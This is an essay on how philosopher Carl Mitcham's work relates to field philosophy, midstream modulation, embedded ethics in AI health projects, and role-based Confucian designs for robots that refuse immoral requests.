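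That year Frodeman and Mitcham used seed money from Mines to start a project called New Directions in the Earth Sciences and the Humanities. They invited mixed teams to propose work on environmental questions about water, received 31 proposals and offered six teams $10,000 each if they raised the same amount elsewhere. The teams met to compare notes, first at Biosphere 2 in Arizona, the site of a failed experiment in interdisciplinary science, and later at Mines, with a trip to the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. Frodeman took the project with him when he moved to North Texas in 2004. It grew into the Center for the Study of Interdisciplinarity, which he and Holbrook directed, with Mitcham as a senior fellow.

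The handbook came out of these meetings. It has 37 chapters, including one by Holbrook on peer review, one that Briggle co-wrote on media, and one by Mitcham and Anne Balsamo on ethics. In his introduction, Frodeman observes that people think of knowledge as they think of money, and believe they can never have enough. He notes that a NASA lunar probe would send back 200 megabytes a day, or about 200 books. That figure now looks tiny, which supports his point. He asks whether knowledge, like other goods in Aristotle's ethics, has a right amount. He comes closest to Mitcham on weakness of will when he remarks that people look to more knowledge when they might instead moderate their desires.

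In *New Directions in Interdisciplinarity* (2007), Frodeman and Mitcham trace the division of knowledge into disciplines back to Aristotle and suggest that a looser approach, closer to Plato's, might better suit the age of Google. They call for a critical interdisciplinarity that extends beyond the university to include dialogue with government and business. Frodeman cites the paper in a later article when he distinguishes narrow interdisciplinarity, such as chemists working with chemical engineers, from the wide kind, in which natural scientists work with social scientists or humanists.

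### Field philosophy and *Socrates Tenured*

Frodeman described his method to a wide public in *Experiments in Field Philosophy* (2010), an essay for The Stone, a *New York Times* column. He compared field philosophers to geologists, who can't control conditions as a chemist can in a laboratory. Geologists have to work with each outcrop as they find it, and they reason by analogy from one site to the next. Field philosophers start from a problem that troubles people who are not philosophers, and draw out its philosophical parts. His group had worked on the water pollution that old gold mines left around Silverton, Colorado, and on a management plan for the Great Lakes fisheries. The people they work with on such projects have deadlines, so a field philosopher may have to offer "good-enough" philosophy in a one-page memo.

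Applied ethicists also want to be useful, but Frodeman, Briggle and Holbrook think most of them fail because they write for one another. An environmental ethicist may be content when colleagues approve of her theory of environmental justice, even if it never reaches the official who decides where waste goes. In field philosophy, non-philosophers are the first audience, and they define the problem at the start.

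In *Socrates Tenured* (2016), Frodeman and Briggle extend the complaint to philosophy as a whole. The modern research university gave philosophers their own departments, where they wrote for peers who also judged their work. Frodeman and Briggle call this the "original sin" of philosophy since 1900, and think philosophers have hardly noticed it. They want philosophers to move between academic work, work with other disciplines, and fieldwork.

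Frodeman and Briggle (2016) call themselves "institutional pluralists" in their reply to Luke Maring, one of the readers who thought they wanted philosophers to give up the university. They do not want that, and would place philosophers in other departments and in university administration too. They grant that teaching is worthwhile, but object that it relies on ideas trickling down to the public.

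Schliesser (2018) raises a harder objection in *Nothing Much for Philosophers*, where he says he cannot see what is philosophical about field philosophy. He argues that it has projects, case studies and clients, like public interest consulting, but that Frodeman and Briggle do not explain which skills the philosopher brings. They are wary of method and specialisation, so a field philosopher could apparently manage with the philosophical tools of 1850. Schliesser contrasts this with the approach of Kristie Dotson, a specialist in the theory of knowledge. She asks activists and social scientists who study Black women what they need from a theory, and works out whether her speciality can supply it.

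Frodeman and Briggle (2018), in *Strawmen at the Symposium*, reply to Schliesser and four other critics that the criticisms prove the book right. They say that philosophers will theorise endlessly about philosophy but will not examine it as an institution with budgets and a bureaucracy. This may be true of many philosophers, but it doesn't explain why a town council should consult one. The 2012 paper has a better answer, which is that field philosophers expose hidden premises and contradictions and connect what different experts know. Schliesser could fairly respond that these are the ordinary skills of academic philosophy, and that people acquire them in the departments the book criticises.

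Results would help their case more than either reply. In *Field Philosophy*, a short statement of the method, Frodeman, Briggle and Holbrook say that success includes helping the world address its problems. Under "Outcomes" they list topics, such as acid mine drainage and climate change, but don't say what changed.

### Did field philosophy come from Mitcham?

There is a reasonable case that it did. The three developed it at CSID, the centre at North Texas. CSID's *History* describes the centre as "New Directions 3.0", and so traces it to the project that Frodeman and Mitcham began at Mines. Mitcham also co-wrote the 2007 call to take interdisciplinary work outside the university. In 1995, he and Waks had already hoped that philosophy would become a public force again.

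Frodeman gives a different account in a comment, evidently his, below Adam Writes Everything's blog post *More Than Field Philosophy* (2016). He wrote that the idea dated from his master's work in geology and was an extension of field science, and that the geology had grown out of his background in Heidegger and phenomenology. *Acid Mine Philosophy* (Frodeman 2003), a talk to geologists about polluted streams in Colorado's San Juan Mountains, supports this account. It gives philosophy the two jobs of identifying the ethical, aesthetic and other philosophical sides of a dispute and showing how the various disciplines fit together in it. The 2010 essay repeats both almost word for word. Frodeman gave the talk a year after his stay at Mines, so Mitcham could have influenced it, but its subject and method are a geologist's. *Socrates Tenured* also uses Lingis, Frodeman's old teacher, rather than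 Mitcham as its model of a nonconformist philosopher.

The University of North Texas' *Our Approach* dates its "field philosophy" at Cape Horn, Chile, to 2000, a year before New Directions, though the label may have come later than the work. Mitcham claims no credit. In an endorsement of Evelyn Brister and Frodeman's *A Guide to Field Philosophy* (2020), he places the book in a wider effort, going back at least to the 1980s, to break with academic specialisation. The idea seems to be Frodeman's. Mitcham gave it an early home and some funding, and put his name to a related argument.

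The three also differ from Mitcham. He spent decades building philosophy of technology into a discipline, while Frodeman and Briggle see disciplines as the problem. Mitcham's humanities philosopher judges technology from outside, whereas a field philosopher begins by accepting other people's description of the problem, and so risks becoming useful on someone else's terms, the danger they see in bioethics. They answer that the terms change as the work goes on, but this depends on the partners being willing to change them.

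Briggle and Frodeman also had some influence on Mitcham. Their later collection, *Field Philosophy*, includes a chapter by Yan Ping and Mitcham on China's gene-edited babies, subtitled "Field Philosophical Questioning". Half of the collection's ten chapters deal with China, and one treats Chinese philosophy of engineering as a case of field philosophy.

### Glen Miller

Glen Miller, the first-named editor of the 2023 volume, trained as a chemical engineer, worked at Mines as a guest lecturer and teaching assistant from January 2009 to May 2010, and received his doctorate from North Texas in 2015. According to his CV, his dissertation compared how a leading philosophy of technology journal and the journal *Environmental Ethics* had treated nature and technology. The topic combines Mitcham's field with North Texas's speciality. The CV doesn't list a supervisor, and no source calls him Mitcham's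 student.

Miller's joint work is easier to document. He revised the article on applied ethics for Holbrook and Mitcham's encyclopedia and wrote several other articles for it. With Mitcham, he published a chapter on phenomenology and engineering (2020) and completely rewrote the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Technology and Ethics" (2021). Miller probably also met his collaborator Qin Zhu through Mines, and by 2011 the two had published a review of a Chinese book on the philosophy of technology.

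Miller teaches at Texas A&M University, where he created a course on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He also reports sharing a National Science Foundation grant of $97,856 for 2024–26 with Zhu at Virginia Tech and Deborah Mower at the University of Mississippi (Miller 2024). The grant is for studying how universities teach AI ethics and what their teachers think of it.

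## How do technology ethics and AI ethics draw on him?

Miller and Zhu's grant shows that people who have worked with Mitcham now study AI ethics, but not that they think about AI in his terms. The best-documented route from Mitcham towards AI ethics starts with a 2006 paper he wrote with Erik Fisher and the engineer Roop Mahajan. The paper is about how to steer new technologies, such as nanotechnology, while people are still developing them, and it does not mention AI.

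### Midstream modulation

Societies have mostly tried to control technology from outside. *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, by Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, traces these efforts from nineteenth-century campaigns for safer machinery to the agencies that regulate food, drugs and transport. Most of these efforts responded to harm that had already happened, and engineers only had to comply with the resulting rules. Governments also kept the agencies that promote a technology separate from those that control it, which discouraged people from bringing social concerns into the research.

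Attempts to act earlier ran into other problems. The US Office of Technology Assessment tried to forecast a technology's effects for legislators, but such forecasts are uncertain. In the 1990s the Human Genome Project paid for research on its own ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), but critics said the programme lacked the capacity to meet its aims. Later reformers wanted "upstream engagement", in which members of the public discuss a technology before its direction is fixed. Fisher and colleagues support this but point out that the public will be absent for most of the work that follows.

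Fisher and colleagues divide the life of a technology into three parts. Upstream, policymakers decide what research to authorise. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out. Downstream, users and regulators decide whether to adopt the results. Policymakers often act too early to know what a technology will do, and regulators often act too late to change it. People in the laboratory know more than the policymakers did and can still change things that regulators cannot. Fisher and colleagues want work in the laboratory to complement upstream and downstream control.

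They take the word "modulation" from Arie Rip, who helped develop a Dutch form of technology assessment. Rip thought that technologies gather so much momentum that people can do little more than adjust what is already going on. Modulation has three stages:

- **De facto:** social and economic considerations shape the research, whether or not anyone notices.
- **Reflexive:** the researchers become aware of these considerations and of their own part in the process.
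- **Deliberate:** the researchers take them into account when they make decisions. The 2006 paper calls this stage "goal-directed".

If a laboratory uses a toxic solvent because it is cheap, cost is already shaping the research, which is de facto modulation. The modulation becomes reflexive when a researcher notices that the choice also affects the people who dispose of the waste, and deliberate when the group compares solvents with those people in mind.

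Moving from noticing to acting is the hard step. Fisher and colleagues admit that greater awareness may not lead researchers to do anything clearly different, and say such a change is not the immediate aim. They also cite Rip and Johan Schot's warning that modulation is an "empty phrase" unless someone specifies its goals. Mitcham's "duty plus *respicere*" has a similar gap.

Mitcham seems to have contributed fairly little to the idea of midstream modulation. The paper cites six of his earlier works, one written with Frodeman, mostly to support its history of efforts to govern science and its observation that engineers make problems manageable by leaving out broader considerations. The central concept is Rip's, and CSPO credits midstream modulation to Fisher alone. Fisher and Mahajan published the accompanying laboratory study without Mitcham.

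### From one laboratory to AI projects

Fisher had tried the approach himself at Boulder, where he held the title of "Embedded Humanist" in a mechanical engineering laboratory in the department where Mahajan taught. Fisher and colleagues say that this kind of reflection may help researchers plan their work and make them more creative. This argument is a good way to win over engineers, who were often reluctant to criticise their work when they saw no practical use in doing so. But these benefits go to the laboratory, and the public might gain nothing from them.

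Fisher then built a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). According to STIR, its usual study lasts 12 weeks. A humanist or social scientist joins a laboratory, observes the work, and regularly uses a "decision protocol", a set of open-ended questions, to discuss with researchers a choice they are making. The visitor shares observations during the work and often helps with the research. STIR ran such studies in more than two dozen laboratories on three continents. It reports that researchers became more aware of the social side of their work, deliberated more, and changed some of their materials and research directions. Fisher wrote or co-wrote some of the studies that STIR cites for these results, so findings from outsiders would be more persuasive. It is also hard to tell from a 12-week visit whether the changes lasted.

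Embedded ethics applies a similar method to AI by making an ethicist a working member of the development team. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche et al., 2025) describes seven health projects that followed a 2019 pilot at the Technical University of Munich. The embedded researchers attend regular team meetings and, where possible, work in the same place as the developers. They also review the ethical literature, interview their colleagues, test data for bias and bring in people the technology will affect.

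Some of the results were quite specific:

- One team examined software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The gap in performance between men and women was wider among old patients than young ones, which left old women at a particular disadvantage.
- An ethicist, a doctor and two software engineers built a program to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. They made sure that it considered a patient's quality of life after treatment as well as the extra years of life.
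- Researchers who studied trials of brain implants found that nobody had properly settled what should happen when a trial ended, such as who would maintain or remove the implant. They concluded that such trials need exit plans.
- In a project on care robots, nursing students suggested ways of using the machines that the developers had not considered. Nurses and engineers later built a model robot out of Lego and agreed on a framework for responsible research.

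The hospital program is the clearest case of ethics affecting what a system does. The X-ray study found a serious bias but did not remove it. The evidence also comes from the embedded researchers themselves, who do not compare their projects with similar ones that had no ethicist. A good engineer or doctor might have noticed some of these things without an ethicist's help.

The connection with Mitcham is also loose. Willem and colleagues mention STIR once, in a list of earlier approaches, and place their work in the tradition of ELSI research on the human genome and of large nanotechnology programmes. Fisher and colleagues discussed both in 2006. Embedded ethics therefore looks more like an approach related to midstream modulation than one derived from it.

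### Do embedded ethicists have enough power?

An ethicist inside a project may see a problem early but be unable to act on it, because other people usually control the budget, the timetable and the definition of success. This has happened in large American consortia on AI in medicine, where the funder required an ethics team but tied continued funding to targets for collecting data. Some ethics teams received their money late, and the funder replaced others with teams the project had not chosen. Engineers sometimes treated ethics as a matter of correcting an algorithm, and few people brought ethical questions to the ethicists' office hours.

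Willem and colleagues answer that the ethicist should help design the project and agree on a role with the rest of the team before the research begins. Supporters can add that an ethicist with a veto might seem like a police officer, and that engineers would then stop mentioning their doubts. Fisher and colleagues reply that nobody should expect work inside the laboratory to succeed without regulation and public involvement.

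These replies answer only part of the objection. Joining early helps an ethicist persuade people, but it does not help much when the project's leaders have listened and still refuse. A protected budget and the right to publish criticism would strengthen the ethicist's position, and neither requires a veto. Without these protections, embedded ethicists, like field philosophers, risk being useful only in ways that others choose.

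### Zhu and Williams's robots

Qin Zhu, who had been a visiting student at Mines, returned there to teach and worked with Tom Williams, a computer scientist, on how robots should respond to immoral requests. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which a robot merely asked for clarification of an ambiguous but unethical command. People wrongly inferred that the robot was willing to obey, and afterwards judged the act more permissible. Robots therefore need to be able to refuse, and their designers have to decide what reasons the robots should give.

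Most earlier work on robot ethics gave robots rules about what is permitted, required or forbidden. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) think rules cope badly with changing situations, so *Confucian Robot Ethics* starts from roles instead. It follows the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who interpret Confucian ethics as a "role ethics", in which being a parent or a friend brings duties and people become good by living such roles well with others. This suits social robots because designers build them for particular roles, such as tutor or carer. The paper also adopts three principles from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. First, a robot must fulfil its role. Second, it should avoid causing people the greatest displeasure when it has other options. Third, it must help people improve morally, unless this conflicts with the first two principles, and refuse to help with immoral projects.

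Traditional Confucianism recognises five central relationships, including father and son, and ruler and minister. Most of them do not fit robots, so Williams and colleagues propose five others: owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. They also sketch how a program might represent a norm:

N := R ∧ C ⇒ A

Here R is the relationship, C is the circumstances, and A is the action that suits both. For example, if X is a police officer and Y is a driver (R), and X is on duty while Y is speeding (C), then X may give Y a ticket (A). A robot can rarely be sure of people's roles, so each part of the formula also has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. Wen, Han and Williams (2022) later produced what they call the first computational approach to centre such roles in a robot's moral reasoning and communication.

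Roles also affect what a robot says. Suppose someone asks it to fetch a wallet that another person left on a desk. It could answer that stealing is wrong, or that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend would not take it.

The second answer still depends on knowing what a good friend does, which a role does not always settle. In *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) address this problem by comparing Confucian and Western accounts of roles. Critics in both traditions object that roles can conflict and that a community may approve of an oppressive role. If a patient refuses medicine, a care robot may have to choose between improving the patient's health and respecting the patient's decision. Zhu and colleagues accept that the robot needs a more fundamental principle for such cases. This weakens their case against rules,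 although they want to combine role-based and rule-based approaches.

### What did the experiments find?

In an early study comparing the two kinds of refusal, Zhu and colleagues found that role-based refusals made a robot seem better at its role. But they found no evidence that these refusals made people reflect more on themselves, the effect a Confucian would most want.

In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, Wen, Kim and colleagues ran four online experiments with 316 participants in all. Participants did a task twice, and in between a robot appealed to either a moral norm or their role to encourage some of them to work attentively. The researchers had expected the norm to work better in such a short encounter. They found instead that appeals to roles may work better when people can reflect on ethical principles, and that a chance to practise afterwards may also help.

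Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) moved to a laboratory for *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, which analysed data from 61 students at George Mason University. Each student earned nine tickets in a draw for $50 gift cards. A robot then described a charity event for students in difficulty and suggested donating some of the tickets. It told one group that helping people in need is morally right, and reminded the other of their responsibilities as fellow students and friends. The median donation was four tickets in the first group and seven in the second.

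This is the most encouraging result for role ethics, but it is not strong. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. Testing for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled the p-value. The role message also named the university and appealed to friendship, so ordinary loyalty could explain the result without any Confucian theory. And because every group received advice, the difference may have arisen because the rule message put people off. Among students who heard that message, those who felt closest to their fellow students gave the fewest tickets, which offers some support for this explanation.

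The group also gave people a chance to cheat in a die-rolling game. Confucian advice reduced cheating when it came from a human, but no kind of advice did when it came from a robot. Together, the experiments give designers a reason to try role-based language but do not show that it reliably improves people's behaviour.

Mitcham is connected to the 2019, 2020 and 2021 robot papers through a shared colleague and university rather than an argument. None of the three lists him in its references. They draw mainly on Ames, Rosemont and Liu, and take much of their criticism of rules from Shannon Vallor's work on technology and virtue. Zhu and colleagues do ask what kind of person a robot's user is becoming, which resembles Mitcham's view that the will to become a certain kind of person is a form of volition, but they could have found that question in Confucius. Mitcham introduced a journal's theme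 on Confucian philosophy and technology in 2020, the year after Zhu's first paper with Williams and Wen, so he may have learned about the subject from Zhu.

### Mitcham's own late work

Mitcham has also written about AI himself, working with Liu in 2024 on how to interpret the knowledge that AI produces in science. His older division of technological knowledge into skills, rules of thumb, laws and theories helps show why this is difficult. A model might correctly predict which molecules will bind to a protein even though nobody can state a law that explains its success. Its ability resembles a craftsman's skill, which also works without a full explanation. But a craftsman learns by handling materials and can show an apprentice what to do, whereas scientists may have only the model's output and a record of how often it was right.

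The same year, Mitcham hypothesized more broadly that ethics is increasingly inadequate for thinking critically about technology, and that political philosophy must do more. This was a considerable change after decades of work on engineers' responsibilities. "Duty plus *respicere*" and midstream modulation both rely on the people doing the technical work. A political philosopher would ask who has the authority to decide what those people work on, and who can stop them.

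The change was gradual. Mitcham had published a paper in 1999 on why the public should participate in technical decisions, and his chapter in the 2023 volume was about political philosophy of technology. These writings partly answer Durbin's complaint about politics.

The American consortia give the hypothesis some support. Their ethicists could identify problems with the data, but they did not control the money or the timetable, and better ethical arguments would not have given them that control. But the hypothesis is easy to overstate, because political philosophers also need ethics to say what power is for and whom it must not harm. Turning to politics also does not settle which politics to adopt. Mitcham's reported sympathy for authoritarian government and his later call for citizens to be "co-engineers" would lead to very different ways of governing AI.

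Few AI ethics papers, if any, build on Mitcham's own distinctions, and this seems just as true of work from 2025 and 2026. Willem and colleagues rely on bioethics and social science, and Zhu and Williams on Confucian philosophy. Listing the 2006 paper among earlier attempts at collaboration does not amount to using his ideas. One likely reason for the neglect is that his distinctions classify technologies and ways of thinking about them, while people who work in AI ethics often need to make decisions, such as whether a hospital should use a particular model. The fourth mode, volition, could still help them, because a test for bias covers the model and its data but not the hospital's reasons for wanting the model.
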